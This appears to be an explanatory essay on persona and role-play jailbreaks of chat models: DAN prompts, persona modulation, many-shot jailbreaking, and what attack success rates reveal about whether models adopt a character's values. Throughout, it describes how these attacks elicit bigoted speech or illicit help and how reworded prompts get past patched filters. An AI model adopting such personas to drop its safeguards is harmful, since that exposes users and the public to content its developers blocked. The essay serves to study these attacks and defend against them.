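# Persona and role-play jailbreaks as evidence of how easily language models adopt a requested character's values

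## What a role-play jailbreak is, and what "adopting values" could mean

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a role-play jailbreak, the user tells a chat model to be somebody else, or fills the conversation with examples of a speaker who goes along with everything, and the model then answers requests it would otherwise refuse. This is a security problem for the companies that run these models, and it also raises the question of what happens to a model's apparent values when it is asked to play a part. The model might take on the character's values, only say what the character would say, or simply stop refusing. We can't tell which of these happened from a count of harmful answers by itself.

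### Where the default assistant comes from

Chat models start out as text predictors. In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict how documents continue, using an enormous body of books, articles, code and forum posts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he is after the same job. A model can't continue the story plausibly without some representation of what each of them wants and knows. The essay calls the characters a model learns to simulate in this way personas. More exactly, a persona is a character, with traits and values, that someone tells, shows or trains a model to speak as. Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, *The persona selection model*, compares personas to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people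 can sensibly discuss although he isn't real.

A developer can turn such a predictor into an assistant just by laying the text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues describe a version from 2021 that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, and the model continued in the same manner. Post-training makes this behaviour far more reliable. Developers run the model on many dialogues and adjust its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The model's refusals come mostly from this stage. The result is the default assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays when nobody has set another persona, and which refuses harmful requests.

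### How a character gets into a conversation

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) represents a chat model's reply as a function of the system message, the dialogue so far, and the user's latest message. Any of these can introduce a character. The system message, or system prompt, holds the instructions that a deployer places before the conversation, and companies often use it to set a persona for legitimate reasons. The paper gives the example of a Socratic tutor, which asks a student probing questions and withholds the answer. None of these inputs changes the model's parameters, so a persona introduced this way lasts only as long as some text in the model's context sustains it.

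A harmless example shows how the main kinds of input differ. If a user asks a typical default assistant which football club is the best, it will decline to take sides. If the user then gives it a direct "pretend you are" instruction, telling it to play a lifelong supporter of one club, it will probably name that club with some warmth.

Persona modulation means choosing a character who is likely to comply with a given request and having the model play it. Someone who wants an unfair tirade against a rival club, for example, might choose a fanatical supporter. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) applied this method to requests that providers prohibit. They put the character in the system prompt for GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna, and in the user's message for Claude 2, which had no system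 prompt at the time.

Many-shot conditioning can give a model a character without naming one. If the context holds, say, a hundred exchanges in which the assistant answers like a partisan fan, the model answers the next question the same way. This relies on in-context learning, the tendency of large models to pick up a pattern from examples in their input. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits Anil and colleagues with identifying the harmful version, where the examples show the assistant answering what it should refuse. The method resembles the fourteen sample conversations that once made a model trained only to predict text helpful. Examples can also lead a model to adopt a specific person's identity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models up to 32 first-person questions and answers about a historical figure's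 life, without the name, and found that the models took on the identity more often as the number of facts increased.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer under a given condition. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so another language model grades them. Both the rate and the grader's judgments need to be interpreted with some care.

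*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes several ways of computing the success rate. A study may average over all attempts, or count a request as broken if any one of N attempts succeeds, or if any of several variants of the attack succeeds. These methods can give very different results. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the average is 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attacks and models use rates that measure different things in this way. A difference between two conditions within one study, with the same requests and the same grader, is much safer evidence than a difference between two papers.

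Graders miss some harmful answers and wrongly flag some harmless ones. If a grader flags a share r of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones, and the true rate of harmful answers is p, the measured rate is rp + f(1 − p). With f at 10%, a model that never complied would still score 10%, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positive rates. Shah and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4, against 300 hand-labelled answers. Of the answers it flagged, 91% were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the rise they report in GPT-4's own rate of harmful answers, from 0.23% to 42.48%, is probably an underestimate.

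Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a study's success criterion from the judge used as a proxy for it, and they observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal. A success rate based on that criterion measures how often a model refuses, not whether it has adopted anyone's values. "Adopting values" could also mean several different things.

### Four things "adopting a character's values" can mean

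In the weakest sense, adopting a character's values means only that the model answers a request the character would answer, as when a model playing a football supporter names a club. A study can show this by giving the same model the same requests with and without the persona and finding that it answers more of them with the persona. That result can occur without the model adopting any values. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, that also get models to comply with harmful requests. These strings don't describe anyone, so refusal can evidently fail without a character. Before attributing compliance to the character, then, one would want evidence that it depends on who the character is, and that an equally long and elaborate prompt about a scrupulous character doesn't have the same effect.

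A second meaning is that the model speaks as the character would. The supporter uses football fans' slang and remembers a cup final from childhood. The evidence for this is role fidelity, which is how closely the model's words and choices match the character it was given. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a grader score each reply from one to five for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for staying in character, which a model fails to do if it mentions being a language model. This kind of speech is easy to produce. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a system prompt describing a historical figure, it answered every question about its name, birthplace and occupation in character. Sometimes a model only partly adopts the character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example in which the open model Gemma 2 27B, told to act as a judge,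 introduced itself as "Judge LawBot" and explained that it was an AI.

With some harmful requests, it is hard to separate answering the question from speaking in character. Shah and colleagues asked GPT-4 an open question about the roles of men and women in society, for example, and it replied in character with a sexist lecture. The grader counted this as a harmful answer, but the harm lay entirely in the opinions, which anyone would expect from a model speaking in that character's voice. Instructions for something dangerous, by contrast, work equally well in any voice.

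A model can also speak as a character without standing by what it says. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 300 in-character answers per historical figure, after which it claimed the figure's identity 98.4% of the time. They then had it assert false beliefs of the period, such as that light travels through an aether, and asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagree. It defended the claim only 14.2% of the time. A real historical figure, such as Darwin, might have wavered too, so the low rate is only suggestive. Still, a heavier form of character training raised the rate to 62.3% under the same challenge, so the test does detect differences in how firmly a model holds to a part.

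Under the third meaning, which is probably what most people mean by values, the model judges unrelated matters as the character would. For example, someone asks the football supporter whether a friend should move abroad for a better job, and the advice leans towards loyalty to one's home town. Showing this requires asking the same model, with and without the persona, questions that neither the persona description nor the original request settles, and finding that the persona shifts its answers towards the character's views.

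Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) come close to this design in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard moral psychology survey with 30 items rated from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 personas. For each item, they averaged the ratings under each persona and measured how widely those averages spread. The typical spread ran from about 0.66 to 1.04 points depending on the model, so moral ratings moved with the persona in every model tested. The measure doesn't show whether the ratings match each character's values, since it records only how far apart the personas are. It also covers only what the models say in answer to a questionnaire.

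Personas look weaker on a harder test, in which characters make choices with consequences. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had models play the characters from there. They reran each of 3,846 decisions with the persona removed, leaving only the character's name, location and memories. They then checked whether the action fell within the range the persona supports, and whether it differed in forcefulness from what the model did without the persona. The models stayed in character when interviewed within the story, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. But in three choices out of four, the model's default action was already within the persona's range, and the persona demonstrably changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. Where the default and the persona differed, the default tended to be more cautious. The researchers graded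 forcefulness on only five levels, from yielding to crossing a line, so they would have missed subtler effects of the persona. Even so, a model can evidently sound like a character throughout while its default dispositions determine most of what the character does.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a much smaller gap. Models were slightly less accurate at picking the option that fitted a stated value when told to impersonate someone who held that value than when told simply to find the matching option. The worst-affected model, Gemini, lost 3.9% on average. But the paper's questions were multiple choice, with each of the four options standing for a value, which makes the character's preference easy to spot. In an open story, the model has to come up with the action itself.

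Last, the model might keep those judgements after the role ends. For example, the user tells it to drop the supporter persona, but its advice about moving abroad still favours the home town. Establishing this requires measuring the model's judgements after the role and comparing them with its judgements during the role and in a conversation that never had a persona. A study also has to specify what it removed to end the role, because deleting a system prompt leaves the transcript in place, and the transcript is itself a set of examples. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that once the system-level instructions were gone, the earlier conversation could either sustain the persona or unsettle it, and that a conversation could appear to recover while the identity behind it had not. A study should therefore ask for judgements as well as for a name. If the persona came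 from training, there is no prompt to delete, and the comparison has to be with the model before that training.

### Why it matters for personas installed on purpose

These distinctions are of interest largely because they apply to personas that nobody regards as an attack. The Socratic tutor is useful only if it keeps withholding answers when a student pleads for them. If it gave in, that would be displacement, meaning the model had lost the persona it was given, whether it returned to the default assistant or took on some other character.

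The stakes are higher in proposals to have models imitate trusted researchers and work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Delegating some of this work is already realistic. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best methods that AI agents devised for reducing ten kinds of alignment failure beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Imitating a particular person is attractive because the model is supposed to take on that person's values too. In the online essay *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, johnswentworth writes that imitation is "about as outer-aligned as the humans being mimicked", meaning that the training target is as good as the people are. But he adds that a model asked for a researcher's writings from the distant future might predict that an AI will have taken over by then. It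 would then produce what that AI would write under the researcher's name, in the researcher's voice but with the AI's judgement.

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, prompted a debate about a more elaborate form of role-play. Clymer sketched a chain in which a model simulates the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doing three months of work, that simulation builds another that can do six months of work, and so on up to decades. Each simulation has to judge whether its successor is faithful, so every one must preserve the researcher's values. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could train an "actress" to play him successfully without her becoming dangerous. Clymer accepted that this might well happen by default, and thought that most of the problem for humans to solve was preventing it in the early simulations. A commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service*,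 a related proposal, suggested comparing an emulation's answers with the researcher's own. That would be a decent check on speech and ordinary judgement, but it wouldn't show what happens when someone puts pressure on the persona.

A model imitating a trusted researcher has to judge as the researcher would on questions no prompt anticipated, and keep doing so through long work and under pressure from people or other systems that want a different answer. Role-play jailbreaks raise doubts about whether it can. If they work because models readily adopt a requested character's values, the researcher's values may be easy to install but just as easy to replace. If they work only because the model stops refusing while its own dispositions persist, the model may only ever have imitated how the researcher sounds.

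## Two explanations of why a requested character changes a model's behaviour

Researchers have explained role-play jailbreaks in two main ways. One explanation, character selection, is that a model can simulate many characters and the text in its context determines which one it plays. On this view, a successful jailbreak makes the model play a different character, one that is willing to answer and also has other opinions and habits. The other explanation is that post-training adds refusal as a separate habit, which can fail while everything else about the default assistant stays the same. The model could then give a harmful answer without any change in its values.

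### How context selects a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chat model to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object and just gives answers that fit their earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and has the model generate its final reply several times, the model will sometimes name different objects, each consistent with all its earlier answers.

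According to Shanahan and colleagues, many characters fit the text at any point in a conversation, and each new line changes which ones fit. A user can therefore lead a model to play a character its designers never intended, even by accident. The researchers also reject the idea that a jailbreak exposes what a model is really like. It does show that the training data included unpleasant people whom the model can imitate, but they think there is no authentic voice underneath, and that it is "role-play all the way down". They were mostly discussing models before post-training, so they leave open how firmly post-training fixes one role in place.

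Bayes' rule makes the idea precise. Suppose the speaker is either the default assistant or a permissive character who answers everything. Then:

posterior odds of the permissive character = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the context

The prior odds are the odds that the permissive character is the speaker, before the model has any context. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the context would be if the permissive character were the speaker. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and the context is a series of example exchanges, each twice as likely under the permissive character. Each example doubles the odds, so after n examples they are 2ⁿ to 1,000.

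| Examples | Odds of the permissive character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97% |

Little seems to change before the fifth example, and nearly all of the change comes between the fifth and the fifteenth. If training had made the permissive character a thousand times rarer, with starting odds of one to a million, reaching even odds would take 20 examples instead of ten. A direct instruction to play the character could have the same effect as ten examples, provided it is a thousand times likelier to appear in text where that character speaks next.

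Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the examples are independent once we know who is speaking, meaning that one exchange gives no further information about the next. Ten near-copies of the same exchange are far from independent, and the tenth adds almost no evidence. Real sets of examples tend to share a topic and a format, and often an author, so multiplying their ratios probably overstates how fast the evidence accumulates.

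Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allowed for slower growth. In their formula, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows in proportion to N^(1−a), where N is the number of examples and a is a discount they estimate from the data. If a were a half and the first example still doubled the odds, reaching even odds in the case above would take about 100 examples. They tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B by giving the model up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and then asking it another question of the same kind. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The formula also predicted well how many examples the persona would need to overtake the default.

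The formula fits impressively well, but it worked similarly on a task with no character in it, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. Examples therefore seem to add up roughly as evidence would, but they might be evidence for a pattern of answering rather than for a character with values. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and considered only two options at a time, the target persona and everything else.

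### How much text it takes to displace a well-behaved character

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the same arithmetic to prove a result about jailbreaks in general. They write a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. One can divide any distribution this way, so the mixture by itself is a very weak assumption. The stronger assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets, so that each sentence drawn from P₋ shifts the log odds towards P₋ by at least a fixed amount β on average.

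Given that assumption, there is always a prompt of only (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences that makes the model behave as badly as P₋, to within a margin ε. The most important term is log(1/α) divided by β. In the worked example, α is 1/1,000 and β is log 2, so this term is about ten, which gives the ten examples. Training that shrinks α, but not to zero, lengthens the necessary prompt only logarithmically.

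A second theorem applies to personas that a deployer installs for good reasons. A well-behaved opening prompt is evidence for P₊, and Wolf and colleagues show, under some further assumptions, that the text needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the prompt's length. So a system prompt delays displacement but can't rule it out. The model's own replies are also evidence. If a tutor has already declined five times to give away the answer, a student has to outweigh those refusals as well as the system prompt.

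Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used its text as a substitute. About three sentences of this text were enough to turn the original chat model disagreeable, and a standard aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times smaller in the version without post-training. They therefore conjectured that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, so that each sentence of it has a larger effect. The estimate is rough, and they leave the conjecture open.

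### Post-training as evidence about the assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this reasoning to post-training. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over possible characters, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant in a dialogue is like. Each post-training example is evidence that gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so context can keep shifting it. A long run of compliant examples would be overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. The model could still call itself the Assistant throughout, so on this view a jailbreak may change the Assistant's traits without introducing another character.

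The most striking evidence for this comes from training that generalises in unexpected ways. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary code began expressing a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Another model, trained on archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Both results are much easier to explain if the model infers what kind of speaker would produce the training data than if training only alters the behaviour it targets. Training on insecure code did not make the model express a desire to harm people when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request doesn't suggest malice.

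But these experiments change a model's parameters, and a jailbreak doesn't. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, come closer to connecting the two. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and fitted a Bayesian curve to how each version responded to growing numbers of examples. Tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the behaviour came back. In effect, the tuned model could still learn from examples about as well as before.

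The Bayesian explanation isn't the only possible one. Across seven tuned models, a logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation had an average error of 0.160, against 0.163 for the Bayesian curve. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Their results on small models trained from scratch also complicate the idea that post-training only changes the prior. This was roughly true of light fine-tuning on good examples, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed more of what the models had learned about each task.

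The persona selection model also implies that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports this for emotion, finding that researchers can read emotional content from a base model's internal activity as accurately as from a tuned model's. Refusal may be an exception, which matters here because jailbreaks remove refusal. Marks and colleagues report that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, appear only after post-training, and that these often relate to behaviours such as refusal.

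Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their model is. At one extreme they describe the "shoggoth" view, in which the underlying network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other is the "operating system" view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. Between these, a simple "router" might choose which character to run. They note that even the operating system view allows for small additions from post-training, such as a content filter on everything the model simulates. If refusal works like that filter, a jailbreak could get past it without changing the character.

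One of their own observations is hard to assign to either explanation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about producing a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in it, and the model always changed the subject. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but a habit of avoiding this particular topic would produce the same result.

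### Refusal as a habit that can fail by itself

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose that jailbreaks work because safety training can fail in two ways, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Their explanation does not refer to a change of character.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions, and avoid harm. These objectives usually don't conflict, but a jailbreak can create a situation where refusing would mean disobeying harmless-looking instructions or breaking off a text in an implausible place. The training to follow instructions and predict text may then outweigh the training to avoid harm. Wei and colleagues apply this explanation to role-play too. An elaborate role comes with many instructions about how to speak, and a standard refusal would violate most of them.

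Comparisons by Wei and colleagues show that this can happen with no character present. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of 32 harmful requests when asked plainly, and to 25% when the researchers added rules about phrasing that ruled out its usual ways of refusing. When they reversed the rules, the figure fell to zero.

Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may understand a request in an unusual form and carry it out because it has learned to refuse only requests in familiar forms. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when they came in a text encoding it had evidently learned to read in pretraining. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence of this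 kind of failure.

The behaviour of Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, suggests how superficial a refusal habit can be. Popular role-play attacks that worked on at least half of the requests with GPT-4 almost always failed on Claude, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing, so it seems to have been reacting mostly to the framing rather than to what the user wanted. Other kinds of attack still worked on it.

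This evidence is not conclusive, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Some of their findings also fit character selection quite well. For example, once a reply has begun agreeably, the model tends to comply. Wei and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which makes an abrupt reversal unlikely. In Marks and colleagues' account, the agreeable opening is evidence that the Assistant is complying, and the model continues the reply accordingly. The two accounts may describe much the same mechanism.

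Which explanation is right still matters for benign personas. If jailbreaks only defeat a refusal habit, their success rates are weak evidence of how stable a model's judgement would be when it plays a researcher. They may be more relevant to a model playing a tutor, because withholding answers from a student who pleads for them is also a kind of refusal, and it conflicts with the same training to do what users ask.

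### Where the two explanations predict different results

Both explanations could be true of the same model, and different attacks may work for different reasons. But the explanations imply different results in at least four kinds of experiment.

| What an experiment varies or measures | If context selects a character | If a refusal habit fails by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A scrupulous character in an elaborate prompt | The model refuses as often as before, or more | The model may refuse less, because the prompt is still demanding and unfamiliar |
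| Judgements unrelated to the request | They move towards the character's views | They stay where the default assistant's were |
| Recognition that the request is harmful | It follows the character's own view of the request | It stays intact while the model answers anyway |
| More and more examples in the context | Compliant examples raise compliance along an S-shaped curve, and examples of refusal lower it | The effect depends on how unfamiliar the context is, or how strongly it conflicts with refusing |

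A scrupulous character is more informative when it complies than when it refuses. A refusal could mean that the model has adopted the character's scruples, or that the instruction to act scrupulously simply added to its other instructions to refuse. Compliance would be strong evidence against character selection. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on language models, found that each of the two personas it tried sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Any role might have this effect, but two personas are too few to establish that. The paper suggests trying personas with no traits, such as a bare name.

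Instruction following also makes tests of unrelated judgements hard to interpret. A model told to play a smuggler may give a smuggler's opinion of taxes simply because the user asked for it. The evidence would be stronger if the model's opinions on other subjects changed when the context contained only examples of compliance and described no character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure such changes. It estimates how strongly Gemma 3 27B prefers each of 500 varied tasks, first with no persona and then under each of fifteen, to show which preferences change together.

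In story experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a persona seldom changed what a character did, which fits poorly with the idea that a model takes on a whole character. One of their characters, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When her persona called for force, she backed down, and so did the model when it played the scene without her persona. If models took on whole characters, one might expect the personas of the best-portrayed characters to change the most decisions. Across 546 pairings of a character with a model, how well the character was portrayed had almost no relationship to how many decisions its persona changed, with rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.09.

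Villains often know that what they are doing is harmful, so a model that still recognises harm while playing one is compatible with both explanations. Recognition helps to distinguish them only when the character would see nothing wrong with the request. It seems possible for a model to recognise harm without refusing. *HARC* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents harmfulness and refusal differently, especially in its later layers, and hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model still registers harm. To test this for role-play, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) places a harmful request and a harmless one with the same topic and grammar inside the same role-play prompt. Any difference in the model's internal activity should then come from the harm rather than the role.

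An S-shaped curve as examples accumulate doesn't show much, because such curves also fit the scrambled financial labels well and ordinary logistic curves closely match the Bayesian ones. A more useful experiment would compare three contexts of equal length: one filled with compliant answers to harmful requests, one with harmless conversation, and one with refusals. If long contexts weaken refusal only because safety training rarely included them, all three should weaken it. If the examples are evidence about the speaker, the context filled with refusals should make the model more likely to refuse.

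## Experiments that assign a harmful character and count harmful answers

ChatGPT users, rather than researchers, created the best-known role-play jailbreak. By early January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people on Reddit were sharing a prompt that told it to be "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character who could ignore OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how prompts like this spread, using 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The original DAN prompt and its close variants stopped spreading after October 2023, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against them. By then users had invented more elaborate versions, some with a second character who always contradicted the first and others set in a fictional world.

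DAN is an odd test of whether a model adopts a character's values, because the character has hardly any. The typical prompt mostly repeats that DAN doesn't have to follow rules, and leaves out what he cares about or believes. When a model answers as DAN, it is hard to tell whether it has adopted a character's values or just obeyed an instruction not to refuse.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreak prompts on 390 questions about things OpenAI's policies disallowed. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time on average, and 99.8% of the time with the most effective prompt. But it answered 41% of the time with no jailbreak, because the questions covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which models often discussed freely. The average prompt therefore raised the answer rate by less than 30 percentage points.

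GPT-3.5 readily wrote a series of political campaign emails when asked directly, but refused under one of the jailbreak personas, explaining that its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires. Shen and colleagues attribute the refusal to a badly designed prompt, which is fair if the aim is to break the model. The refusal is also a small piece of evidence for character selection, since a model that had merely stopped refusing would have written the emails.

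OpenAI's update of November 6, 2023 cut the success rate of about 71% of the prompts to below 10%. However, changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Such light rewording presumably leaves the character much the same, so the update had apparently helped the system recognise familiar wording rather than made the model less likely to play such characters. Blocking role-play altogether would also have blocked ordinary requests to play a character in a game or story, which most of the jailbreak prompts closely resembled.

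### The persona modulation experiment

Shah and colleagues used characters with more substance than DAN, such as a propagandist for questions about disinformation. They listed 43 categories of harm that providers prohibit. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one question, invented five characters likely to give a harmful answer, and wrote three prompts for each character. With three answers to each prompt, this came to 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. As a baseline, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question with no persona.

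| Model | Harmful answers without a persona | Harmful answers with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

One sentence in the paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its tables agree on the figures above.

The paper emphasises that harmful answers from GPT-4 became 185 times more common. This ratio is fragile because only two of the model's 860 baseline answers (0.23%) were harmful, and one more would have cut it to about 122. The rise of 42 percentage points is much more secure. If the grader made errors at the same rate as in the hand-labelled sample, where it missed about a third of the harmful answers, the true rate with a persona was nearer 60%.

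The experiment's evidence about values depends on the questions, and many of them were innocuous. GPT-4's safeguards kept it from writing very explicit ones. For the category of advocating genocide, for instance, it wrote a question about population control methods. Other questions were about the model's perspective on different sexual orientations, or some ways that information can be used. A default assistant would normally give harmless answers to questions like these. The low baseline therefore probably reflects many harmless answers as well as refusals, though Shah and colleagues don't report the number of each.

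This makes the experiment better evidence for character selection than it might seem. If the default assistant would have answered a question anyway, a failure to refuse can't explain why the answer became bigoted, so the persona must have changed what the model said.

But the experiment supports only the claim that the model speaks as the character would. The researchers chose each character to fit the question, so a bigot was asked about the people he despises and a propagandist about spreading his views. None of the characters was asked to judge anything unrelated.

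Shah and colleagues also did not test a scrupulous character as a control, as later experiments did, so the length of the prompts, rather than the character, might explain some of the drop in refusals. Length is a less plausible explanation for the bigoted answers, because a long prompt about a kind librarian would be very unlikely to produce a speech against immigrants.

### Opinions and usable help

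Across the three models, the personas worked best at eliciting opinions and propaganda. The average rate of harmful answers was 96.3% for promoting xenophobia, 83.0% for disinformation campaigns and 80.7% for sexism. The rate was 17.8% for identity theft, 10.4% for computer malware and 3.0% for theft.

The pattern has exceptions. The rate for advocating genocide was only 28.1%, while tax evasion reached 67.4% and advice on illegal activities 62.2%. Since each category had a single question, a high rate may also reflect that question more than the category. The published examples suggest that answers in even some of the practical categories mostly expressed attitudes. Asked how information can be used, Claude 2 gave a speech about blackmailing enemies and toppling governments. Asked for unusual ways to achieve goals, GPT-4 listed manipulation, misinformation and blackmail, then added that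 these methods were highly unethical. A criminal character seems unlikely to have added that warning, which sounds much more like the default assistant.

An opinion voiced in character, like GPT-4's sexist lecture, is part of the performance. If a novelist asks for a bigoted landlord's view of his tenants, a bigoted speech is the correct answer. The speech can still do harm, for example if someone posts it as sincere propaganda, but the rate of such answers is close to a measure of how faithfully the model plays the role.

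Usable help requires knowledge that the character can't supply. A persona can make a model sound like a master forger, but the model has to know how forgery works and disclose it despite its training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies contrasts getting a model to say something toxic once with reliably extracting "harmful, accurate information". Shah and colleagues' grader looked for harmful content related to the category, and they acknowledge that it didn't assess whether the information was hard to find elsewhere.

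When a person adjusted the persona prompts and continued the conversation, GPT-4 gave detailed instructions for making an illegal drug and for laundering money. These examples were selected, so they show that such help was obtainable in 2023 but not how often. They also suggest that the low rates for practical categories came partly from grading only the first reply.

The ranking of the three models also counts somewhat against the view that the personas simply defeated refusal training. Vicuna, the smallest and most openly available of the three, was the least vulnerable. In the body-shaming category, 91% of Claude 2's answers were harmful, compared with only 2% of Vicuna's. Claude 2 may have been more vulnerable because it was better at playing the parts. This is only a guess, since the comparison covers just three models and Claude 2 received its persona in the user's message rather than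 in a system prompt. In 2026, researchers investigated more directly by rerunning the attack prompts on open models and looking for changes inside them.

### How newer models fare

The old DAN-style attacks have almost stopped working on the best-defended models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. One group of attacks applied fixed disguises to each request, including DAN-style role-play, encodings and encyclopedia-style framing. An attack counted as successful if a majority of a panel of three other models judged the answer harmful. In 46,956 attempts on each model, these attacks succeeded 85 times against Opus 4.8 (0.18%) and 21 times against Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco doesn't give a separate overall figure for role-play, but it can account for no more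 than these 85 and 21 successes.

Attacks that adapted to the target's replies succeeded more often. In the most effective one, an attacking model wrote several versions of a request and refined those that drew promising replies. This attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. A single persuasive rewrite, which could use role-play, appeals to authority or hypothetical scenarios, succeeded on 3.7% and 0.5%, respectively. These rates aren't comparable with Shah and colleagues' 42%, because the requests were more openly harmful and the graders were stricter.

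In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared models from four companies in July 2026. They drew on 67 attack techniques, including personas, role-play framings and planted examples of earlier compliance, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their graders required specific help relevant to the request, so an answer that only spoke like a villain would not have counted.

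| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 were thus still open to attacks built from publicly known techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an estimated $278 for Gemini and $58 for Grok. We can't tell how much the personas contributed, since most attacks combined several techniques. A model with a zero in the table may still be breakable, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the target's replies, the kind that worked best for Franco.

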